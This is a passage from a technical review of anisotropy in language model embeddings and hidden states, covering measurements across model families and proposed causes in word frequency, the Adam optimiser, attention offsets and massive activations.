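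The second measure was the partition-function ratio, which Machina and Mercer applied to the input and output embeddings instead of the hidden states. All the Pythia models had nearly isotropic input embeddings. For the output embeddings, the models with at least 410 million parameters scored between 0.73 and 0.82, while the best score in earlier work was 0.52. Centring the output embeddings brought their scores close to 1. Short vectors can also push this ratio towards 1, so the scores are stronger evidence of isotropy when combined with the low cosines.

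Machina and Mercer found no steady rise in anisotropy across 21 training checkpoints, contrary to earlier accounts. The output embeddings of Pythia-70M lost isotropy abruptly at the start, recovered gradually, then declined again from about a third of the way through training until they were almost completely anisotropic. Pythia-410M had the same early fall and recovery but did not collapse later. The ratio for Pythia-6.9B declined slowly and settled at about 0.77. Machina and Mercer could not explain what triggers the collapse in Pythia-70M.

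They did find a difference in the final normalisation step. This step, called layer normalisation, takes a hidden state h, subtracts the average of its d entries and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain gᵢ and adds a learned bias bᵢ:

output entry i = gᵢ · zᵢ + bᵢ

where z is the standardised vector. The bias is the same for every token, so it is a common offset by construction. If the scaled vectors have no offset of their own and their entries vary about equally before scaling, the bias produces an average cosine of roughly

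|b|² / (|b|² + |g|²)

This is 0.01 when the bias is a tenth as long as the gain, and 0.5 when they are equally long. Of the models Machina and Mercer compared, the large Pythia models had the shortest biases, both in absolute terms and relative to the gains. During training, their biases stayed short while their gains grew. In Pythia-70M, the biases and gains both grew as isotropy fell.

Earlier theoretical work had used the same step to argue for anisotropy. The entries of z always sum to zero, so every output has the same dot product with the vector (1/g₁, …, 1/g_d), equal to the sum of all the bᵢ/gᵢ. Unless that sum is zero, all the hidden states lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Machina and Mercer point out that even almost evenly spread vectors can all lie on one side of a plane, because their distance from it may be tiny.

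They describe the large models as optimising the final normalisation for isotropy, but the training loss has no isotropy term, and they acknowledge that they found only an association. The short bias could result from something else in training. They also suspect that separate input and output embeddings help, since the large Pythia models have them. But Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M also have them, and they were the least isotropic models in the comparison. GPT-NeoX-20B, which resembles Pythia in design and training data, scored clearly worse than the large Pythia models. Settling the question would require training otherwise identical models with and without shared embeddings.

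Machina and Mercer also compared isotropy with accuracy on 14 classification tasks across the checkpoints. Isotropy and accuracy fell together on every task in Pythia-70M but showed no consistent relationship in Pythia-410M or Pythia-6.9B. A collapse in isotropy late in training may be a useful warning sign in small models, whether or not it causes the loss of accuracy.

### Current models and many languages

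Recent surveys, including the one by Holmström and colleagues, still find strong anisotropy, but its pattern across layers differs between model families. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* covers nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. The Gemma models had high average cosine similarities through most of their layers and a sharp drop in the final layer, much like the large Pythia models. Gemma normalises vectors both before and after each attention and feed-forward step, which might keep their directions close together, and its large vocabulary may require more distinct vectors in the final layer. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

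The survey also compared 30 languages, from English and Spanish to Twi and Wolof, and ranked them by the amount of text in a large public web corpus. In the middle layers of Llama and Qwen, languages with less text had higher average cosines, with rank correlations between −0.85 and −0.93. IsoScore had no consistent relationship with the amount of text there. Both measures pointed the same way only in the final layer:

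| Family | Text amount and average cosine, final layer | Text amount and IsoScore, final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | −0.88 to −0.95 | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| Qwen3 | −0.58 to −0.74 | 0.48 to 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 | −0.25 to −0.42 | 0.25 to 0.53 |

The pattern is strong in Llama, which has the weakest multilingual abilities of the three. It is doubtful in the largest Gemma model, where both correlations have a size of 0.25, below the roughly 0.36 that a rank correlation across 30 languages needs to be significant at the 5% level. Factors other than the amount of text also have an influence. Amharic, the only language in the sample that doesn't use the Latin script, was an outlier in its group and shares no tokens with the others. Tokenisation could matter for the other languages too. If a tokeniser breaks a language into a small set of short fragments, a random pair is more likely to contain the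 same fragment twice, which would raise the average cosine.

Trott and Rivière examined whether isotropy was related to performance in monolingual and multilingual encoders. They measured performance by how well the distance between two uses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" as food and as an animal, predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. The multilingual models did worse on this test and were less isotropic, especially in later layers. On its own, isotropy only marginally helped predict the differences in performance, and the number of tokens per word was a much better predictor. Higher isotropy was associated with better performance once they accounted for the other factors, though this is only a correlation.

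### Sharp changes between adjacent layers

*Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026) examined a narrower set of hidden states, taken only from the last token of multiple-choice prompts, where the model is about to choose an answer. The questions came from four benchmarks, and the five models tested came from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. IsoScore rose from about 0.004 in the early layers to a peak of about 0.012. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, these two scores correspond to about 17 and 50 evenly used directions. After the peak, IsoScore dropped sharply from one layer to the next, between layers 23 and 24 in Qwen3-8B and between layers 16 and 17 in Llama-3.1-8B.

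A peak in isotropy in the middle layers seems to contradict the bell-shaped anisotropy that Razzhigaev and colleagues found. Both studies removed the mean, so centring can't explain the difference, which probably comes from the choice of tokens. A sample of last tokens leaves out the first tokens, which have massive activations, and contains little of the variety of ordinary text.

The drop coincided with the appearance of clusters, one for each answer letter. On one benchmark, the answers that Coskun and colleagues decoded directly from Qwen3-8B's hidden states were right 33% of the time just before the drop and 96% just after it. Separating the answers lowers IsoScore because the centres of four clusters span at most three directions, so more of the total variance falls along those directions as the clusters move apart.

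Larger drops in IsoScore went with higher accuracy. The rank correlation between the change in log IsoScore and accuracy was −0.84 across all models, tasks and prompt styles. The change in intrinsic dimension was almost uncorrelated with accuracy. Differences between the benchmarks may explain part of the IsoScore result, since they vary in difficulty and number of answer options, and either could affect how clearly the clusters separate.

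Coskun and colleagues also removed the ten largest principal components at several layers. Removing them just before the drop in isotropy made little difference, but removing them just after it reduced accuracy by up to 40%. They interpret this as evidence that the drop is causally important. A simpler reading is that the largest components hold the answer clusters at that point, so removing them deletes the answer along with the anisotropy. Qwen3-8B lost little accuracy because its later layers rebuilt the clusters. A test of anisotropy itself would have to even out the variances while keeping the information about the answer.

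### Mamba and other architectures

The cone also appears outside text transformers. Godey and colleagues found it in transformers for speech and images, and *Lost in State Space* reports it in Mamba-130M, a language model without attention. Mamba is a state-space model, which means it keeps a running summary of the text, called its state, that it updates at each token and uses to compute that token's output.

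Raw states taken after the model had read a whole sentence had an average cosine of 0.9999 between different sentences, which implies an offset about 100 times as long as the spread. Outputs taken at the end of each 32-token stretch of text also had an average cosine of 0.9999 on a set of sentence pairs.

The evidence is inconsistent for a third kind of vector, the average of all the token outputs in a sentence. For ten sentences on unrelated subjects, the average cosine was 0.453, and the study concludes from this that the anisotropy belongs to the raw state and not to the model as a whole. But on the larger set of sentence pairs, the average cosine was 0.9966. Some of those pairs are similar in meaning, which would raise the figure, but probably not by that much. Until someone explains the difference, only the result for the raw state is reasonably secure, and it comes from a single small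 model.

Even at a cosine of 0.9999, the small deviations of the raw states around the offset still carried usable information. A classifier trained on this kind of state identified the sentiment of film reviews with 79% accuracy. Another classifier, trained to judge whether sentences were grammatical, assigned all 1,043 test sentences to the same class, which the study attributes to an input that hardly varies.

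## Causes in word frequency, the training loss and the optimiser

The surveys show where anisotropy occurs but don't establish its cause. An early explanation concerns the output embeddings in the prediction head. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer to translate English into German, using the same embeddings for input and output. They found positive cosines between almost all pairs of token embeddings. In comparison, word2vec vectors and the output weights of a small handwritten-digit classifier were spread around the origin. Gao and colleagues attributed the difference to the many rare tokens in a language model's vocabulary.

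### How the loss pushes rare tokens

At each prediction, the model has a last hidden state h and gives every token i a probability pᵢ. The training loss is −ln p for the token that actually comes next. Its gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and for the output embedding eᵢ it is

(pᵢ − 1) · h, if i is the correct token

pᵢ · h, if i is any other token

Training moves each embedding against its gradient. The correct token's embedding therefore moves towards h, and every other embedding moves directly away from h in proportion to the probability that the model gave its token.

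An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 1/50,000. Over a million predictions, the embedding of a token that occurs once is pushed away from the hidden states with a total weight of about 20 and pulled towards them with a weight of almost 1. A token that makes up 1% of the text gets about the same total push but is pulled 10,000 times. Early in training, the embeddings of rare tokens therefore move mostly away from the hidden states, while those of frequent tokens move towards them.

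The training loss pushes the embeddings of two rare tokens away from the same hidden states with nearly equal strength, and neither token is the target often enough for the pulls towards its own contexts to separate them. Both embeddings therefore drift roughly in the direction −m, where m is the mean of the last-layer hidden states, regardless of what the tokens signify. If the hidden states were spread evenly around the origin, m would be zero and the pushes would largely cancel. The explanation therefore works only if the last-layer hidden states already share an offset from the origin, even a small one.

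The loss can make a small offset grow. A gradient descent step on the hidden state h moves it towards the correct token's embedding and away from the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their predicted probabilities. While those probabilities are still nearly equal, these steps on balance move hidden states towards the embeddings of frequent tokens. If those embeddings already point partly along m, and those of rare tokens point partly against it, this lengthens m, and a longer m strengthens the pushes.

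The process slows as the model learns how common each token is. Once a token's average predicted probability matches its frequency, the pushes and pulls on its embedding have equal total weight. In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) projected the embeddings of a small language model onto two dimensions during early training. The rare tokens separated from the rest first, and the other groups followed.

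Some of this drift is probably useful. A rare token should have a low probability in almost every context. Unless the prediction head has a separate bias for each token, the model can only keep that probability low through the dot product between the token's embedding and the hidden state. An embedding that leans away from m has a low dot product with most hidden states.

### What the theorems assume

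Gao and colleagues first analysed a token that never occurs in the training data, holding every parameter fixed except that token's embedding. The loss then falls as the embedding's dot products with the hidden states become more negative. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the embedding that minimises the loss is infinitely long and may point in that direction.

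Such a direction exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the hidden states (the set of all their weighted averages). The final layer normalisation almost guarantees this, but Machina and Mercer's objection applies here too, because the offset may be too small to produce much drift.

The theorem also doesn't establish a narrow cone of embeddings. If the hidden states are all close to m, nearly every direction with a negative component along m qualifies, and these directions fill about half the space. The gradient argument is more specific because it predicts a drift along −m.

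To extend the result to tokens that occur rarely, Gao and colleagues divided the training sentences into those without the token and the small fraction ε that contain it. Let f(e) be the average loss on the sentences without it, as a function of the token's embedding e, and g(e) the average loss on the others. The total loss is

(1 − ε) · f(e) + ε · g(e)

They assumed that f curves upwards by at least α in every direction, that g curves downwards by no more than β and never exceeds B in size, and that ε is below α/(α + β). The squared distance between the best embedding for the total loss and the best embedding for f alone is then at most

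4εB / (α − ε(α + β))

The embedding of a sufficiently rare token should therefore end up close to where it would be if the token never occurred. Two rare tokens are both absent from nearly every sentence, so their versions of f are almost identical and their best embeddings should be close together.

The assumption about α is hard to meet. The curvature that one hidden state contributes to f is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the token's predicted probability, and this is almost zero for a rare token. The bound can therefore become useless for the rare tokens it is meant to describe. A penalty on embedding length would supply the missing curvature, but engineers often leave embeddings out of such penalties.

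As a remedy, Gao and colleagues added a loss term that penalises high cosine similarity between embeddings. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020) prove in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the embeddings can still degenerate under certain conditions despite this term.

### A shift common to all embeddings

Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021), in *Too Much in Common*, argue that the vectors drift in common directions rather than occupy a narrow cone. At any training step, all embeddings except the correct token's get an update in the same direction. Over a training run, these updates leave the embeddings with shared components. They named this the common enemy effect. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Biś and colleagues also found that the embeddings are almost perfectly isotropic when measured from their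 own mean. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the embeddings have a common offset and no strongly dominant direction.

An offset shared by all output embeddings has no effect on the model's predictions. Adding a vector c to every embedding adds the same number, c · h, to every logit, and the softmax cancels it. The loss therefore gives the model no reason to create the offset or to remove it. The gradients reflect this, because they sum to zero at every prediction:

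Σ pᵢ · h − h = 0

The pull on the correct token exactly balances the combined push on the others, so the common enemy effect can't shift the mean embedding by itself. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk therefore looked for the cause of the shift in the optimiser.

### How Adam moves the mean

Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. The updates to the output embeddings then also sum to zero, so the mean embedding stays where it started. This remains true with momentum, which replaces each gradient with a running average of recent ones. Individual embeddings still move, and those of rare tokens can drift together while those of a few frequent tokens move further in the opposite direction.

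Most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. It keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and updates the parameter by

−learning rate · average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

Adam divides each update by the square root of the average squared gradient, plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Rare tokens have small average squared gradients, so Adam enlarges their updates. In GPT-2-style models, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that a token's average squared gradient was roughly proportional to its frequency, and a straight-line fit explained 85% of the variation on average. A token that is 100 times rarer than another therefore moves about ten times as far for a gradient of the same size.

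An example with three tokens shows the effect on the mean. Suppose token A is correct in eight of twelve predictions, B in three and C in one. The model keeps giving each token a probability of 1/3, and every hidden state has a component of 1 along the common direction. Each token's gradient along that direction is −2/3 when the token is correct and +1/3 when it isn't. The table gives the total movement after twelve predictions, in multiples of the learning rate. For simplicity, the average squared gradient covers all twelve predictions.

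| | A | B | C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times correct | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Sum of gradients | −4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Average squared gradient | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Movement with gradient descent | 4 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Movement with Adam | 6.9 | −2.3 | −8.0 | −1.1 |
| Movement with Coupled Adam | 8.5 | −2.1 | −6.4 | 0 |

Adam divides A's gradients by 0.58 (the square root of 0.33) but C's by only 0.37, so C's drift outweighs A's movement and the mean shifts away from the hidden states. Coupled Adam, proposed by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, replaces each token's average squared gradient with the mean over the whole vocabulary, which is 0.22 in the example. It then divides all three tokens' gradients by 0.47, so the updates sum to zero again. In a real model, it does this separately for each embedding coordinate and uses standard Adam for all other parameters.

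The derivation covers only the gradients from the output layer. If a model shares its input and output embeddings, the same vectors also get gradients from their use as inputs, and those gradients need not sum to zero.

### Training runs with Coupled Adam

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained pairs of models that differed only in the optimiser for the embeddings. Each model used the same embeddings for input and output. The smaller models followed GPT-2's design, with 125 million, 355 million or 760 million parameters, and were trained on 5, 10 or 20 billion tokens of web text. Each combination was run three times with different random seeds.

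Coupled Adam raised the isotropy of the embeddings, measured by the partition-function ratio, in every combination, from 0.10–0.44 to 0.83–0.98. The length of the mean embedding, relative to the average embedding length, fell from 0.63–0.82 to 0.01–0.03. The longest embeddings tended to belong to rare tokens with standard Adam and to frequent tokens with Coupled Adam, which is what the theory predicts if Adam exaggerates the movement of rare tokens. Cosines between the embeddings also matched people's ratings of word similarity much better, with the correlation rising from at most 0.16 to at least 0.55.

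The effect on the models' performance was much smaller. The table shows three of the nine small combinations and all the larger ones, with standard Adam before the arrow and Coupled Adam after it. Accuracy is an average over seven tasks, including commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension.

| Parameters and training tokens | Isotropy | Test loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million, 5 billion | 0.43 → 0.97 | 2.85 → 2.86 | 36.0% → 35.7% |
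| 125 million, 20 billion | 0.10 → 0.83 | 3.03 → 2.97 | 34.6% → 35.0% |
| 760 million, 20 billion | 0.28 → 0.94 | 2.68 → 2.65 | 38.5% → 39.2% |
| 1.3 billion, 26 billion | 0.50 → 0.96 | 2.433 → 2.448 | 40.2% → 39.6% |
| 2.6 billion, 52 billion | 0.51 → 0.86 | 2.257 → 2.273 | 45.1% → 44.1% |
| 1.3 billion, 105 billion | 0.40 → 0.82 | 2.278 → 2.277 | 44.6% → 44.7% |
| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | 0.34 → 0.65 | 2.131 → 2.129 | 49.0% → 49.2% |

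Coupled Adam helped the small models most when they were trained on 20 billion tokens, where it lowered the loss at all three sizes. The larger models had a newer design, similar to Llama's. With about 20 tokens per parameter, which is near the most efficient use of computing power, Coupled Adam made both their loss and accuracy worse. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk attribute this to larger training batches, which meant fewer updates for the same amount of text. With four times as much text, Coupled Adam lowered the loss by only 0.001 to 0.002. Each large model was trained only once per setting, so differences this small could be due to chance.

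The mean embedding also shifted somewhat in the large models despite the coupling, reaching 0.14 of the average embedding length in the longest run. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that the input-side gradients caused this, but did not test the idea.

Further runs with the 125-million-parameter model suggest that isotropy matters little for the loss. Changing the step size for the embeddings moved the isotropy ratio from 0.97 to 0.01, but the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. The low ratio comes mainly from the length of the embeddings. At the largest step size, their average length was about 22, compared with about 4 at the normal setting, and the length of the mean embedding was still only 6% of that average.

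When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained the embeddings with plain gradient descent and momentum, the mean embedding hardly moved, as the derivation predicts, and isotropy reached 0.98 or 0.99. These embeddings were more isotropic than those trained with Coupled Adam, but the model's loss after 20 billion tokens was higher, at 3.00 compared with 2.97. Standard Adam's loss was 3.03. They also cite concurrent work in which a single effective learning rate for the whole embedding matrix did slightly worse than standard Adam.

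### Weakening the push on rare tokens

Yu and colleagues tested the role of rare tokens by altering their gradients. They trained a six-layer decoder on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and divided the vocabulary by frequency into 30% frequent, 50% medium and 20% rare tokens. In one run, they kept the rare tokens' embeddings at their random starting values.

Overall isotropy rose from 0.293 to 0.739, but the frozen rare-token embeddings were still random vectors, which are nearly isotropic anyway. The result for frequent tokens is more informative, because their embeddings trained as usual and their isotropy still rose from 0.426 to 0.840. When Yu and colleagues unfroze the rare tokens partway through training, the rare tokens' isotropy fell steeply, and the frequent tokens' isotropy then declined too. Rare tokens therefore affect the rest of the vocabulary, possibly through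 the growth of the hidden states' offset described above.

As expected, freezing made the model worse at predicting rare tokens. Perplexity on those tokens (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) rose from 814 to 3,018. Overall perplexity hardly changed (20.77 against 20.78), because rare tokens make up so little of the text.

Yu and colleagues then blocked individual parts of the rare tokens' gradients, always keeping the pull towards contexts where the token is correct. The push away from contexts where a frequent or medium-frequency token is correct caused most of the harm. When they blocked only the push away from other rare tokens' contexts, perplexity on rare tokens was 645, almost ten times as high as when they blocked the more harmful push.

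Their method, adaptive gradient gating, weakens the harmful push without removing it. It counts how often each token occurred during the most recent pass through the data and divides by the number of training steps in that pass. If this rate is below a threshold, the method treats the token as rare and multiplies the push by the rate, so a token that occurs once in 100 steps receives 1% of the original push. A second gate protects the rarest tokens from pushes when the correct token is also rare but slightly more common.

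In the main language-modelling experiment, gating gave the following results:

| | Standard training | With gating |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropy of embeddings | 0.377 | 0.813 |
| Perplexity, frequent tokens | 13.30 | 13.35 |
| Perplexity, medium tokens | 146.47 | 146.44 |
| Perplexity, rare tokens | 438.67 | 75.39 |
| Perplexity, all tokens | 15.51 | 15.51 |
| Different rare tokens in generated text | 91 | 345 |

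The gain on rare tokens doesn't show that isotropy improved the predictions. A weaker push leaves rare tokens with higher probabilities in all contexts, including those where they are correct, which lowers their perplexity even if their embeddings are no more meaningful. The slightly worse result on frequent tokens fits this reading, and it cancels the gain in the overall figure. The generated text also contained more distinct rare tokens than the human text (345 against 300). When Yu and colleagues combined gating with another method that discourages repetition, the number rose to 453.

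The experiments are stronger evidence about causes because changing one part of the gradient produced a large change in the geometry of the embeddings. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk consider the result consistent with their own, since Adam magnifies the gradients of rare tokens.

### Sharing the training signal between similar tokens

Yu and colleagues weakened the push, but another option is to give rare tokens more pulls. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues, 2024) does this by changing the target of the training loss. Normally the target is a probability of 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Syntactic smoothing gives the correct token 1 − α and divides α among the other tokens, mostly to those that play similar grammatical roles. To measure similarity, Diehl Martinez and colleagues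 counted how often each token belongs to each of twelve word classes, such as noun and verb, and compared the counts.

If tᵢ is the target probability of token i, the gradient for its embedding becomes

(pᵢ − tᵢ) · h

Training now pulls a rare verb wherever its predicted probability is below its target, including in many contexts where another verb is correct. Ordinary label smoothing, which divides α evenly among all tokens, has a similar effect without using grammatical information. With α at 0.2 and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, every wrong token has a target of about 0.000024, and training pulls any token with a lower predicted probability instead of pushing it away.

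Diehl Martinez and colleagues trained small RoBERTa-based encoders (eight layers, 12.75 million parameters) on a 10-million-word collection resembling the language children encounter. They measured the average cosine between the hidden states of random tokens at each layer, then averaged over the layers. The "paced" version in the table lowers α steadily from 0.8 to 0 during training.

| Training method | Average cosine | Frequency bias | Grammar test |
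|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 0.513 | 9.8 | 71.4% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.402 | 5.5 | 73.2% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.403 | 2.7 | 73.0% |
| Syntactic smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.397 | 2.9 | 73.2% |
| Syntactic smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.338 | −0.2 | 72.1% |
| Syntactic smoothing, paced from 0.8 | 0.310 | 5.2 | 72.2% |

In the grammar test, a model is correct on a pair of sentences if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Frequency bias is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between pairs where the grammatical sentence has the more frequent words and pairs where it has the less frequent ones.

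When α was 0.2, grammatical information made almost no difference to the cosine, which fell to 0.402 with uniform smoothing and 0.397 with syntactic smoothing. Grammatical information made more difference when α was 0.5. Both methods also stop the model from becoming too confident, which could change the hidden states for reasons unrelated to rare tokens.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between frequency bias and average cosine across all their models and the checkpoints from the second half of training. But the paced model had the lowest average cosine and still had more frequency bias than the model with uniform smoothing at 0.5, whose average cosine was 0.403. Frequency bias and anisotropy are therefore correlated during training, but reducing one doesn't reliably reduce the other.

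After further training on specific tasks, the results were mixed. All the syntactic smoothing models did better than the standard model at judging the sentiment of film reviews, scoring 83.5 to 85.2% against 82.9%. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the standard model scored 69.6%, compared with 67.2% for the model with α at 0.5 and 67.7% for the paced model.

### From embeddings to the middle layers

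The experiments with Coupled Adam and gradient gating measured only token embeddings. An offset in these embeddings could reach the hidden states through the input if the model uses the same embeddings for input and output. In the 125-million-parameter model trained with standard Adam on 20 billion tokens, the length of the mean embedding was 0.82 times the average length of the embeddings. That corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.67 between random vocabulary items, if the embeddings have similar lengths. How much of the offset remains in the middle layers depends on the size of what the blocks add. The offset may also differ in running text, because frequent tokens make up most of it.

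The output layer can also affect anisotropy, because the difference between the output embeddings of frequent and rare tokens favours an offset in the last hidden states. An offset common to all output embeddings has no such effect, since it cancels in the gradient for the hidden states. But the learned bias in the final normalisation step can supply the hidden states' offset without any change in earlier layers. This fits the association between short bias vectors and isotropy that Machina and Mercer found in the Pythia models.

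This explanation does not fully account for the cone in the middle layers of Pythia-6.9B. The model's input embeddings are nearly isotropic, so the transformer blocks must have created the cone. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed in LLaMA3 8B that the blocks also create the dominant direction that comes with massive activations.

Of the three training changes, only syntactic smoothing was measured in the middle layers, and it lowered the average cosine in every one. The choice of loss can therefore affect hidden states throughout a small encoder. The effect need not pass through the token embeddings, because the changed targets alter the gradients of every parameter.

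Word frequency and Adam together explain the offset in token embeddings well, but only partly explain the offset in the last layer. They can't be necessary for every cone, since Godey and colleagues also found one in speech and image transformers, which have no vocabulary of rare words. Cones also appear in character-level language models, which have hardly any rare tokens.

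## Causes in self-attention and in the structure of language

In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey and colleagues look for a cause of anisotropy in the attention step. Other researchers have traced the dominant directions of the middle layers to a few extreme values that early layers write into a few tokens. Bernas and colleagues argue from the distribution of language that frequent tokens push training towards a few directions.

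### Cones without rare words

Godey and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states in five language models that read characters or bytes instead of word fragments. It was clearly raised in at least one layer of all five. Two of the models, CharacterBERT and CANINE-s, still predict words or word fragments, so the training loss could be pushing rare items away. The other three (ByT5, CANINE-c and MANTa-LM) use characters or bytes for both input and output, and their similarities were higher still. Some bytes are far more common than others, but a byte vocabulary has no long tail of thousands of rare items.

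In three families of speech models, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the vision transformers had a cone in some layers, but ViT had low cosines throughout and MiT was close to isotropic. Networks built mainly on convolutions, which combine neighbouring patches of an image, were mostly isotropic, except for ResNet-50. Batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean, could explain this in some of them, but not in ConvNeXt, which doesn't use it.

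Godey and colleagues also tested whether a common offset accounts for these cones. For each model, they checked whether layers with a longer mean vector had higher average cosines. They found no significant relationship in several models, including GPT-2, HuBERT and CANINE-c, and concluded that anisotropy doesn't always go with an offset. But the test ignores how far the vectors spread around their mean. If the offset and the spread both grow with depth, the cosines can still fall. The results have also proved hard to interpret. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reported that an offset could explain the cone in some convolutional networks but not in vision transformers, while the 2024 version reports the reverse.

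### What an offset does to attention

An attention layer consists of several parallel heads. Each head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head takes the dot product of token i's query with the key of each token j that token i can attend to, and divides the result by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Attention is sharp when most of the weight falls on a few tokens, and diffuse when the weights are nearly equal.

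If the hidden states have a mean m, the average query is W·m + b, where W is the head's query matrix and b is its bias, which some models omit. The average key has the same form, with its own matrix and bias. An offset in the hidden states therefore generally produces offsets in the queries and keys. Godey and colleagues argue that training favours these offsets because they make dot products larger, which makes it easier for attention to become sharp.

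The argument needs a refinement, because only some of the larger dot products affect the weights. Write each query as the average query q̄ plus a deviation u, and each key as the average key k̄ plus a deviation v:

qᵢ · kⱼ = q̄·k̄ + uᵢ·k̄ + q̄·vⱼ + uᵢ·vⱼ

For a given token i, the first two terms are the same for every key, so they cancel in the softmax. An offset in the keys therefore doesn't change the weights, but an offset in the queries does, through the term q̄·vⱼ. For example, two keys in a head with 64 dimensions might differ by 2 along the direction of the average query. If the average query has length 1, their scores differ by 0.25 and one key gets 1.3 times the weight of the other. If it has length 10, the scores differ by 2.5 and the ratio is 12.

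This term doesn't depend on i, so it makes every token favour the same keys. A large query offset is a way of getting attention that is sharp but takes little account of which token is asking. (In models such as Llama, which rotate queries and keys according to their position, q̄·k̄ varies with the distance between two tokens and no longer cancels. The offsets can then create a fixed preference for certain distances.)

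### Measurements in untrained and trained blocks

Godey and colleagues tested how adding the same offset to every embedding affects attention before any training. They set up a single transformer block with BERT's random starting weights and fed it 16 sequences of 512 random token embeddings, with the same random vector added to each embedding. As they increased the length of that vector, the highest attention weights rose and the lowest fell. The effect was slight at small lengths.

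The block's outputs also had slightly higher average cosines than its inputs, whatever the length of the added vector. The increase occurred even without an added vector, so sharp attention is probably not the cause. Diffuse attention gives all the tokens in a sequence nearly the same average of values, which is a common offset.

The evidence from trained models comes from checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of BERT models that Google researchers released for studies of this kind. In almost every head, the average query and the average key became aligned during training, in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last. Their dot product also grew in magnitude. The entropy of the attention weights fell in all layers, so attention became sharper. Other random seeds gave similar results.

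The alignment can't have caused the sharpening directly, because q̄·k̄ is one of the terms that cancel in BERT, but it may be a by-product. If training lengthens the average query along the direction in which the keys differ most, and the keys also have an offset along that direction, the average query and average key will line up. Measuring the size of q̄·vⱼ over training would test this. Godey and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and acknowledge that they haven't shown that sharp attention requires offsets.

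### How a few values become enormous

Massive activations connect attention to the dominant directions of the middle layers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and found some up to 100,000 times larger than other activations. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token of a text and the first full stop or line break.

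Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how these extreme values arise, mainly in Llama and Qwen models. They count each attention step and each feed-forward network as a separate block. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, the fourth block adds the extreme values and the 62nd cancels them by adding similar values of opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the 14th of 72 blocks adds them, and the 70th and 72nd remove them. The values persist in between because each block adds its output to the vector it receives, and the middle blocks add values to those coordinates that are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

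The blocks that write the values are feed-forward networks of a type that multiplies two linear functions of its input, one of which first passes through a gate. For the tokens concerned, the gate changes almost nothing, so each output coordinate is approximately a sum of products of input entries. In the affected coordinates of Llama 2 7B, a single direction s dominates this sum:

output ≈ λ · (s · x)² = λ · d · cos²θ

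Here x is the normalised input, which has length √d, θ is its angle to s, and λ is a large constant. (The paper's last line has √d · cos θ, which appears to be a slip.) For a random input, cos²θ is about 1/d, so the output is about λ. If cos θ is 0.5, the output is λd/4, or about 1,000λ in a model with 4,096 coordinates. The affected coordinates share almost the same s, so they become extreme together and in nearly fixed proportions.

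The first token lines up with s because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weights are all 1, so the attention step applies the same linear map to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary item at the start of a text and found that at least 98% of them developed massive activations in each of the seven models, including 99.93% in Qwen3 8B. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so the same map approximately applies to them.

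Two other papers trace massive activations to a narrow source. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes their sudden appearance to the normalisation and weights of a single layer, after which the activations' direction stays stable. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one coordinate of the input to the feed-forward network acts as a switch. Once its value is large enough, or in some models small enough, the output takes the shape of certain columns of the weight matrix, which already have the pattern of a massive activation. The paper also argues that an explanation from earlier in 2026 holds for only a few models. Such a switch could still fit the account based on a direction s, if s lies mostly along that coordinate.

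### From massive activations to attention sinks

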